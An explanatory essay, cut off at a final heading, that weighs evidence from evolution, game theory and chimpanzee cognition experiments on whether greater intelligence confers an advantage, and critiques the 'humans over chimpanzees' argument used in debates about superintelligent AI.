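# Does greater intelligence confer an advantage? Arguments from evolution and game theory

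## What it means for intelligence to confer an advantage

Intelligence is the general capacity of an animal, a person or a machine to learn, predict and plan. Biologists have long asked why a few lineages evolved a great deal of it while most survive with very little. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, ask more narrowly whether a player who thinks further ahead or remembers more does better. Both questions bear on a familiar but rarely stated argument: the smarter competitor wins, so natural selection favours intelligence, and still more intelligence would therefore be worth having.

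Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, recently made the opening claim at a conference. He said we know of only one case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

Each step in the argument can fail independently. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), a critique of the argument that AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats, yet they do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. She also mentions tic-tac-toe, where nobody can outplay a competent opponent because there is no room to improve on competent play. Even if the smarter competitor wins, selection need not favour it. An animal that wins every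 contest over food but burns more energy running its brain than the extra food supplies will leave fewer young than its duller neighbour. And even if selection favoured intelligence for millions of years, it may since have stopped, in which case we can't infer from that history whether a further increase in intelligence would be an advantage.

### A claim that can come out true by definition

One influential definition of intelligence makes the opening claim very hard to test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common. They found an individual dealing with an environment, some goal to succeed at, and enough novelty that the individual has to learn. They condensed these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this definition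 as one of the candidates. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies and robots, and the definition suits that purpose because it assumes nothing about senses or hardware.

Defining intelligence as the ability to get what one wants is close to useless for asking whether intelligence confers an advantage. Under that definition, "the more intelligent competitor wins" means "the competitor who is better at getting what it wants gets what it wants". The definition also equates intelligence with power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, as Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026).

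Legg and Hutter's definition is partly defensible because it covers a range of environments. A competitor could be better over the whole range and still lose in the one where it lives, so whether intelligence helps in a particular contest remains an open question. But the definition still makes it true in advance that intelligence is an advantage on the whole, which is the claim in dispute.

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) pointed out the same problem in research on animals. He took an existing definition of human intelligence, "the ability to grasp the essentials of a situation and respond appropriately", and replaced "appropriately" with "adaptively". Intelligence is then adaptive by definition, which leaves no puzzle about what it is for. Calling intelligence an "ability" or a "skill" creates a milder version of the problem, because few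 people would doubt that an ability or a skill is good to have.

People can also change what they mean by "intelligence" partway through an argument. According to Häggström (2021), Müller and Cannon claim that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other, when it needs the same notion in both.

From here on, intelligence means the ability to learn, predict and plan across many kinds of task, measured separately from how successful its owner is. This is close to ordinary expert usage. A statement signed by 52 researchers, which Legg and Hutter quote, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher, similarly uses intelligence to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general",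 and he separates that skill from the goals it serves. Humphrey proposed that an animal displays intelligence when it changes its behaviour by valid inference from evidence. By "valid" he meant only that the logic is sound, so his definition also leaves open whether the animal benefits.

In practice, researchers have to measure something narrower than intelligence, such as a score on a learning task or the number of moves a player looks ahead. These measures are never fully independent of success. Psychologists trust IQ tests, for example, partly because the scores predict how well children do at school.

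### Four questions inside the word "advantage"

Fixing the meaning of "intelligence" does only half the work, because "advantage" is just as slippery.

An advantage can make the winner better off overall, or only better off than its rivals. Height in forest trees is an advantage of the second kind. A tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light, so they must grow too, and the whole forest ends up taller with no more sunlight to share. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* (2018), a model of how such competition shapes trees, found that the evolved form was always far from the most productive one, because competition for light forces trees to put resources into large trunks. Every tree could have done better if all had stayed short.

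The total value of a trait also differs from its marginal return, which is the value that a further increase in the trait adds. Humphrey remarks that even Einstein could not have scored above 100% at O-level, the exam that English schoolchildren then sat at about sixteen. Knowing mathematics helps a great deal in that exam, but having Einstein's ability rather than a well-prepared pupil's would add almost nothing to the score.

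A group can benefit enormously from clever members who individually gain very little from their intelligence. Grace's AI Impacts essay compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from the accumulated and shared intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them.

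Finally, biologists measure advantage by fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, whereas in ordinary life people look at power, income and rank. Legg and Hutter joke that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A childless billionaire succeeds by the everyday measure but not the biological one, so we can learn little from billionaires about what natural selection favours.

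### What selection does with an expensive trait

Humphrey opens his essay with a story about Henry Ford, who is supposed to have sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left in them, so Ford concluded that the kingpins were too good and ordered worse ones. Humphrey argues that natural selection limits waste at least as strictly, so we should not expect animals to have abilities far beyond what their lives demand.

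The reasoning depends on intelligence having large drawbacks. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, write that brains need a great deal of energy and nutrients, and bigger brains need more. An animal with a bigger brain must therefore spend longer foraging or take more risks to forage, which may expose it to predators, and it has less time for everything else.

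Let B(x) be the number of surviving offspring gained from having intelligence at level x, and C(x) the number lost. Fitness is B(x) − C(x). Selection raises x as long as one more step adds more to B than to C, and stops where the two additions are equal. Suppose that successive steps of intelligence bring a hundred animals 10, then 6, then 3, then 1 extra surviving young, and that each step also loses them 4. The first two steps bring net gains of 6 and 2, so together they give the animals 8 extra young. A third step would bring a net loss of 1, so animals that take it leave fewer descendants and the species settles at two steps.

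So a species can owe much of its success to its brain and still be under no pressure to evolve a larger one. For brains to start growing again, either the cost curve or the benefit curve has to shift. A richer diet might lower the cost, or a harder problem might raise the benefit. Dunbar and Shultz complain that researchers often confuse these two kinds of change. Better food can explain how an ancestor could support a large brain, but only a benefit can explain why large brains spread. Dunbar and Shultz also warn that virtually all studies on the subject rest on correlations between species; nobody has measured the two curves directly.

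### Payoffs, equilibrium and types that spread

How much an animal gains from being clever can also depend on how clever the others are, and biologists use game theory to study this. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Payoffs can stand for money, points or offspring. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

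The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two neighbours can each cooperate, say by sharing food, or defect by taking what the other shares and giving nothing back. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore gains by defecting whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1 each. They would each earn 3 if both cooperated, so an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another possible outcome.

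Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, players in a zero-sum game have no interests in common, since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if the winner scores 1, the loser scores −1 and a tie gives both 0. In equilibrium, each player picks among the three options at random with equal chances. Someone who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, even a much cleverer one. If a clever player wins some other zero-sum contest, the players' total stays the same. Grace notes in the AI Impacts essay that if everyone invests in getting better, they may all end up no better off than before.

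Game theory does not require players who think. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into wide use in biology in 1973, and in their approach an animal may simply inherit its strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the usual rule for how the mix of types changes. A type's share of the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its own payoff and divided by the population's average payoff, so its share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

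Suppose half the population in the table cooperates and half defects, everyone meets at random, and the payoffs make up the whole of fitness. Cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors 3, so the population average is 2.25. Under the rule, the cooperators' share falls from a half to a third after one generation and to about 18% after two. Selection favours defectors in each generation because they do better than their neighbours, even though their spread lowers the population's average payoff from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50, and eventually towards 1.

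The outcome depends a good deal on whether individuals meet at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which individuals on a grid play only with their neighbors. Defectors still take over when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is far higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation, but cooperators and defectors both persist when it is only slightly higher.

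### Humphrey's social argument

A well-known theory of why intelligence evolved holds that brains use a lot of energy and that the benefit of intelligence depends on one's rivals. The theory is usually credited to Humphrey's 1976 essay, although his postscript says that Alison Jolly had anticipated several of the essay's points in a 1966 paper on lemurs.

If selection removes spare capacity, as in the example of the kingpins, it is puzzling that apes have so much intelligence they don't seem to use. They reason impressively in the laboratory, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains seemed to lead the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Even the chimpanzees' well-known practice of fishing for termites with a probe looked to him like learned routine. A researcher who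 tried it could not work out beforehand which probe to use or where to push it in, and did best by copying an experienced chimpanzee.

Humphrey argues that apes and monkeys need intelligence to deal with each other. He gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, whose real difficulties, in his reading, began when Man Friday arrived. An animal in a complex group benefits from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring others inside it. It has to predict companions who are themselves predicting and reacting, so the problem changes as the animal tries to solve it. Humphrey compares this to chess, where a player can't rely on stored knowledge alone.

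Social competition changes the trade-off, because rivals get harder to outwit as chimpanzees get cleverer, while termite mounds get no harder to exploit. Humphrey's argument has two conditions: cleverer animals must do better socially, and animals that do better socially must leave more offspring. If both hold, genes that make an animal better at outwitting its companions will spread, and each generation will face cleverer rivals than the last. He called this a ratchet. Later researchers, who have simulated the process, call it an arms race, in which each competitor's improvement raises the value of improvement for the others. Both of Humphrey's conditions are factual claims that could turn out to be false. He also points out that an animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. He therefore expected the process to end, most likely when intelligence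 became a burden and settling a social "argument" took more time than the animals could spare.

Dunbar and Shultz object that the theory does not explain why animals stay in groups where cleverer companions exploit them. Loose herds would give just as much scope for exploitation, yet hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture neither scheme nor have large brains. Humphrey's partial answer was that the young learn how to find food in the group, which makes up for the trouble of living in it. He also conceded that some species did not seem to fit, since wolves looked too simple-minded for their complicated societies and orang-utans too clever for their simple ones, and that nobody yet had an agreed way of measuring either intelligence or social complexity.

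## Chimpanzees and humans tested on the same tasks

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and the human brain is roughly three times the size of theirs. When humans and chimpanzees take the same tests, humans do far better on some tasks and no better on others. In one game, chimpanzees came closer than people did to the play that game theorists predict. These results fit badly with what Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, named the general intelligence hypothesis, the idea that the extra brain simply makes humans better thinkers. If that were true, humans should beat chimpanzees at nearly every mental task by a similar margin.

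### Memory for briefly shown numerals

The best-known result in the chimpanzees' favour is Inoue and Matsuzawa's 2007 study of a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed up for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and a group of students both got roughly 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*.

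However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the researchers took his final scores, while the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the 210-millisecond task, and both matched Ayumu. Cook and Wilson then trained two students to beat him, according to *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024). Two people is a tiny sample, but Ayumu is only one chimpanzee, and a few trained humans are enough to refute the claim that humans can't do this.

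Other work on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, gives mixed estimates for chimpanzees. Collins reports that a 2022 review by Read, Manrique and Walker, *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put chimpanzees' capacity at about two items, the level of a child of four or five. In a different test, chimpanzees had to search boxes without returning to ones they had already chosen. The best remembered at least four boxes, and one youngster remembered more than seven, according to an article in The Conversation.

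### The inspection game

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had chimpanzees play a simple form of hide-and-seek. In each round, two players press Left or Right without knowing what the other will press. The Matcher wins if they press the same side, and otherwise the Mismatcher wins. One of the researchers compares the game to an employee who wants to play video games only when the boss isn't looking, and a boss who wants to look in while the employee is playing.

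*The Marvelous Machiavellian Mind Reader*, a blog essay on the experiment from The Scholar's Stage, quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's description of the payoffs. The payoffs are in pieces of apple, with the Matcher's listed first.

| | Mismatcher: Left | Mismatcher: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: Left** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Matcher: Right** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

Neither player can safely settle on one side. If the Matcher always pressed Left, the Mismatcher would always press Right, so the Matcher would switch to Right, and the Mismatcher would then switch to Left. In equilibrium, both choose at random, each with odds that give the other no reason to prefer either side.

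Let *r* be the probability that the Mismatcher presses Right. The Matcher then earns 4(1 − *r*) on average from pressing Left and *r* from pressing Right. These are equal when 4 − 4*r* = *r*, so *r* = 4/5. Now let *m* be the probability that the Matcher presses Right. The Mismatcher earns 2*m* from Left and 2(1 − *m*) from Right, which are equal when *m* = 1/2. So the Matcher should press Right half the time and the Mismatcher 80% of the time.

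This result is strange because only the Matcher's rewards depend on the side, yet the Matcher should choose both sides equally often. The larger reward for matching on Left tempts the Matcher to choose Left, so the Mismatcher has to avoid Left just enough to cancel the temptation. If the Matcher's reward is *a* for a match on Left and *b* for a match on Right, the Mismatcher should press Right with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), while the Matcher should press it with probability one half whatever *a* and *b* are.

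Six chimpanzees at Kyoto University played three versions of the game, with different rewards for the Matcher. In equilibrium, the Mismatchers would press Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The chimpanzees in that role pressed it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Martin and colleagues also had 16 Japanese students and 12 men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, play the version in the table. Averaged over both roles, the humans' choice rates differed from equilibrium by 13.5 percentage points and the chimpanzees' by 2.

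Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, overstated the result when it announced that chimpanzees "consistently outperform humans" in such contests. Each species played only its own kind, so no chimpanzee ever beat a human, and playing closer to equilibrium doesn't necessarily win more apple. With the payoffs in the table, a Matcher in equilibrium averages 0.8 pieces a round and a Mismatcher averages 1. If both players tossed coins, the Mismatcher would still average 1 but the Matcher would average 1.25, so the pair would win more apple than the chimpanzees did despite being further from equilibrium.

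The choice rates also don't show the order of the choices. A Mismatcher who repeatedly pressed Right four times and then Left once would match the 80% rate exactly but would lose to any opponent who spotted the pattern.

### Why the chimpanzees came closer

Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees are as good as humans at this kind of contest, or better. Chimpanzees constantly compete over rank, and their young keep practising by wrestling and chasing, while human children turn to cooperative play between the ages of two and four. The researchers also cite Matsuzawa's "cognitive tradeoff hypothesis", which holds that human ancestors lost some quick perception and memory as their brains made room for language.

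For evidence, Martin and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the choices. In the model, a player holds a belief about how likely the opponent is to press Right, and after each round moves that belief towards what the opponent just did by a fraction called the learning rate. If the belief is 50% and the opponent presses Right, a player with a learning rate of 0.2 moves to 60%, and one with a rate of 0.05 moves only to 52.5%. The chimpanzees had the higher learning rate, which might explain how they found the equilibrium. But the difference was only modestly significant (p = .040), and to get it the researchers left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which the animals pressed one side almost regardless of what the opponent did. Dropping one species' least responsive sessions is bound to make that species look more responsive, and the researchers say that their conclusion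 needs more work.

They also cite Ayumu's memory. In a harder version of his task, nine numerals appear on the screen, and the other eight disappear as soon as the player touches the lowest. Ayumu did this with more than 80% accuracy, and as of 2014 nobody had shown a human matching both his speed and his accuracy. But practice improved people's performance on the 210-millisecond task, so it would be rash to treat this as a difference between the species.

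Practice could explain the game results too. The chimpanzees had taken part in earlier touch-screen studies, and they played many more rounds than the humans. Martin and colleagues answer that the chimpanzees were still closer to equilibrium than the students over the first 400 rounds of the shared version, which is as many as the students played. That is a fair reply, but it does not account for anything the chimpanzees had learned from the other two versions, which the humans never played.

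The chimpanzee pairs were mothers and their offspring, who may have known each other's habits unusually well. The researchers reply that relatives should compete less fiercely, which would move their play away from equilibrium, and Caltech adds that the men in Bossou also knew each other very well. But knowing an opponent's habits and going easy on them are separate effects that could work in opposite directions.

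Motivation is easier to rule out. The students played for one-yen coins and a winner in Bossou took home about a day's earnings, yet both groups ended up equally far from equilibrium.

Henrich blames imitation, arguing that people copy others automatically, which helps a Matcher but hurts a Mismatcher who glimpses the opponent's move. In both species Mismatchers responded more slowly than Matchers, as if they had to suppress an urge to copy, and in related human experiments the delay vanished when both players wore blindfolds. But the students sat back to back, according to Caltech, and they did no better than the men in Bossou, who faced each other across a table. The Scholar's Stage also doubts that humans imitate compulsively, and prefers a suggestion by Kenneth Payne, a writer on strategy, that people can't stop trying to read the opponent's mind when they would do better to attend to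 probabilities and payoffs.

*Game Theory Metrics of Human Choice Behavior*, a thesis from American University, makes a similar argument. Its author repeated the human half of the experiment and again found that people did not play the equilibrium. They tended to switch sides after a win and stay after a loss, as gamblers do when they feel that a run of luck must end. The author interprets this as a sign of higher cognition, because forming a false theory of chance takes abstract reasoning. That may be right, but if so, the extra reasoning made people play further from equilibrium.

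Dozens of other experiments have found the human shortfall, so it is well established. The evidence for the chimpanzees' success comes from six animals in three families at one institute, and it would be good to see the result replicated in other chimpanzees.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

More recent experiments have compared chimpanzees with a model of rational choice instead of with people. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about which box held food and let them choose one. They then gave a clue that favoured another box and let them choose again. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger than the old one and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. An animal that just followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in both cases.

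The abstract of a June 2026 talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, reports two experiments of this kind, each with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the effect was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, tested whether they would notice that a clue had been worthless all along. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In a version with sound, the chimpanzee heard something rattle, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which explained the noise, or a leaf, which didn't. The chimpanzees switched to the other location more often after seeing the picture or the stone, although no new evidence pointed there.

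This behaviour fits Humphrey's definition of intelligence as valid inference from evidence, and is hard to explain as a habit of following the latest clue. It is less clear whether the chimpanzees also reflect on their reasons. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, agreed but was agnostic about what reflection consists of in an animal without language.

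In a social experiment also covered in the talk, a chimpanzee chose a location, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. Sometimes the chimpanzee could see that the competitor had looked at evidence, but not what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This result only just reached significance (p = .043), so it is much less secure than the other results. If it holds, chimpanzees can treat a rival's choice as information and judge how good that information is.

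### Sixteen tasks, from counting to copying

Herrmann and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children that young because they wanted humans who could talk but had not yet learned to read or do written arithmetic. Some of the scores, as percentages of correct responses, were:

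| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Following a reward as containers change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Judging combined quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Locating a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Pointing to show where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
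| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children and the chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, though each group did better on some of them. The children scored about twice as high on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that a general increase in intelligence would have put the children ahead on both sets of tasks.

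There is some reason to doubt the tie between chimpanzees and children. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to the apes', which surprised the researchers. Either monkeys are about as clever as apes or the tasks are too coarse to detect the difference, in which case they might also miss differences between chimpanzees and children. The chimpanzees compared with the children were also ten years old on average, so the tie doesn't show how they would compare with ten-year-old humans.

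The social scores have a different weakness, because humans designed and ran the tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape, and that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting. They add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. They take this as a sign that living in human culture selects for social skills, but it could also mean that the tasks partly measure how well an animal gets on with people.

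Guessing also narrows the gap between scores, because a subject who knows nothing will still be right half the time when there are two hiding places. In that case, scores of 85% and 61% would mean that the children knew the answer about 70% of the time and the chimpanzees about 22%. Subjects can't guess a demonstrated solution, so part of the larger gap on copying comes from the way the task works. But even after correcting for guessing, the 48-point gap is well short of the 76-point gap on copying.

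*Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one copying task in which the experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children did what the experimenter had done, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. The battery had only three copying trials, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between 86% and 10% across more than two hundred subjects leaves little doubt that the children were better at copying. A chimpanzee may well use a rival's choice to decide where food is, but it is much less likely to learn a new technique by watching someone use it.

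Adult humans would surely beat adult chimpanzees on most of the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this adult advantage largely to what children learn from other people, and they expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

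## Human dominance over chimpanzees as an argument

Chimpanzees' survival over the next few centuries depends largely on human decisions, but chimpanzees have no influence over whether humans survive. Writers on AI often cite this asymmetry to argue that a machine more intelligent than humans would control the human future in the same way. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) describes a similar argument, the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but the human lineage evolved bigger brains, which led to world domination, while gorillas changed little.

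Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans differ little from chimpanzees in their genes and in the design of their brains.
2. Humans control the future of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no such control over humans.
3. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
4. Therefore a being as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would have similar control over humans.

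The argument's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He gave the most detailed version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long report on how quickly a self-improving AI might become more capable. The first chapter of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Humanity's Special Power".

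The three premises alone do not establish the conclusion. Intelligence could explain everything humans have achieved so far, and further increases in it could still bring little additional advantage.

### A small change in the brain

The argument's genetic premise, that humans and chimpanzees have very similar DNA, is usually stated as a percentage. A biology textbook from Macmillan gives King and Wilson's 1975 figure of 99% identical DNA, while Yudkowsky uses 95%. He writes that a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments. He thinks there was no time for larger changes, because humans and chimpanzees have had only a few hundred thousand generations to diverge. Complicated organs evolve slowly, since selection can't favour a gene B that helps only carriers of gene A until A is common.

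This premise suggests that a modest change in design can have enormous results. In a debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, yet no chimpanzee has got 10% of the way to the Moon (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

A small genetic difference can produce a large difference in intelligence, so "a comparable step above humans" is ambiguous. If it means a comparably small change in design, the argument is weak, since most small changes to a brain do nothing useful. If it means a comparably large gain in intelligence, we need a way to measure the gain between chimpanzees and humans. Moon rockets can't be the measure, because then the claim that intelligence explains the rockets would be true by definition. Tests don't give a single number either, since small children and chimpanzees scored about equally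 on physical tasks but were far apart on copying.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related worry in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of their book's online supplement. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it is hard to say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to call them equal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Ayumu's memory for numerals puts chimpanzees level with humans. However, the argument from human dominance also depends on how much smarter humans are, which the sibling comparison doesn't establish.

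### Chimpanzees and leopards

If intelligence explains human control over chimpanzees, we might expect smarter animals to control less intelligent ones elsewhere. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one, and looks at other pairs. Chimpanzees don't dominate the lions and leopards that live alongside them, and these cats quite often kill chimpanzees. The author, who claims no expertise, knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area runs the ecosystem or wipes out the animals that threaten it.

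The post concludes that a qualitative difference separates humans from all other animals, and that being the smarter of two species isn't enough to win. Readers suggested several candidates for this difference, including weapons, stored food and knowledge that builds up over generations. One reader argued that if no animal could make better weapons than its rivals' natural ones, human-level intelligence wouldn't be worth the drawbacks of a big brain.

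A threshold like this would preserve the premise that intelligence explains human control but weaken the conclusion. Suppose an animal's control over its surroundings stays near zero until its intelligence reaches some level, then rises sharply. Chimpanzees would gain little from being cleverer than leopards because both are below that level. Intelligence above the human level would bring another such gain only if there were a second threshold, and having crossed one is poor evidence of another. The post's author thought there might be a second threshold but had seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

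Yudkowsky himself relies on thresholds, at which a small difference changes the outcome. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies out if every 1,000 neutrons give rise to 999 new ones, but grows until something stops it if they give rise to 1,001. He expects a similar threshold between a mind that can barely improve itself and one whose improvements lead to further improvements.

### Brains, language and guns

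The most common rival explanation is that humans control chimpanzees by using what people have learned from each other. The forum post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* attributes a person's power over a chimpanzee to guns and metal cages, which many people developed by trial and error rather than by pure thought. Language let them pass on each improvement. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also credits technology.

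The timing supports this explanation. David Chapman's *Better without AI*, quoted by a reader of the LessWrong post, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Stewart-Williams writes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that the high point of chimpanzee culture is the same as it was ten thousand years ago, getting termites out of mounds with twigs. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in the same period, and their brains can't have improved nearly enough to account for that. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but adds that much of this may concern things like digesting milk.

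But Chapman probably goes too far about early humans. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* reports that hominins, the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees, were making stone tools 2.6 million years ago. Modern apes cannot learn to strike flakes off a stone in the same deliberate way, even with intensive coaching, so a lack of teachers can't be all that holds them back. This also counts against the forum post's suggestion that chimpanzees might be clever enough for every step toward making a gun and lack only the language to pass each step on.

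In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding attributes human dominance to both biology and culture. He writes that individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate closely within their groups. These traits made symbolic language and cumulative technology possible. But the earliest humans learned no mathematics because nobody could teach them, even though they presumably had about the same potential to learn it as people do today.

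The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities are "a specialized product of natural selection" and not a by-product of intelligence. Other researchers disagree, favoring what Stout and Hecht (2017) describe as "individual cognition" accounts, in which humans have more complex cultures primarily because individuals evolved greater intelligence.

It may be impossible to divide the credit for human dominance between intelligence and learning from others. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and suggests that they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. An untaught human wouldn't understand it either. If the result depends on both, asking what share each contributed is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. We can still ask what would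 change if only intelligence increased, and the argument from chimpanzees needs an answer to that question.

A commenter on the forum post makes the best case for a large advantage, arguing that intelligence and language both matter and that computers store knowledge extremely well. A local copy of Wikipedia, for example, takes up only 20 gigabytes. A machine could therefore begin with most of what humans have written down. But humans would have that knowledge too, so the machine would not have the advantage over them that libraries give humans over chimpanzees.

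### What selection favoured in chimpanzees

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that humans pulled far ahead but offers a different reason. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that natural selection in chimpanzees was not primarily favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture, which had little to do with a chimpanzee's daily tasks. When selection has not strongly favoured an ability, a few simple changes may improve it enormously, just as an untrained person can improve their running in a month by far more than an Olympic athlete can.

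On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects a change in what selection favoured, so it is a poor guide to what more intelligence adds when a process has consistently favoured it. Christiano expects AI to improve more smoothly because its developers are always trying to make it useful. He also argues that human intelligence greatly benefits groups, but selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing their knowledge on to the next generation.

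Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the jump is informative regardless of what selection was favouring. A brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of building a nuclear plant. He concluded that some small changes must improve thinking in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across one. He accused Christiano of setting aside the only known case and assuming that progress is smooth. They could both be right, because the human case shows that such jumps are possible, while Christiano gives a reason to expect fewer of them once people are deliberately searching for improvements.

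*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives rough probabilities to three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. It gives 45% to the one closest to Christiano's view, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in animals like chimpanzees. It gives 40% to the idea that cultural skills are of little use without better general and social skills, and 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex for chimpanzees to evolve.

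Experiments by Lewis and Laland support the idea that culture becomes useful only when other skills are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill will reach an average of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals, including the inventor, before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture far more valuable, and a species could become much more powerful without becoming much more intelligent.

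The essay gives two reasons to doubt Christiano's explanation. First, chimpanzees already behave altruistically, so it is odd that they did not also evolve simple forms of culture if these would have been even more useful to them. Second, people may overlook simple improvements for a long time, as AI researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*.

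### Returns to intelligence in the hominin record

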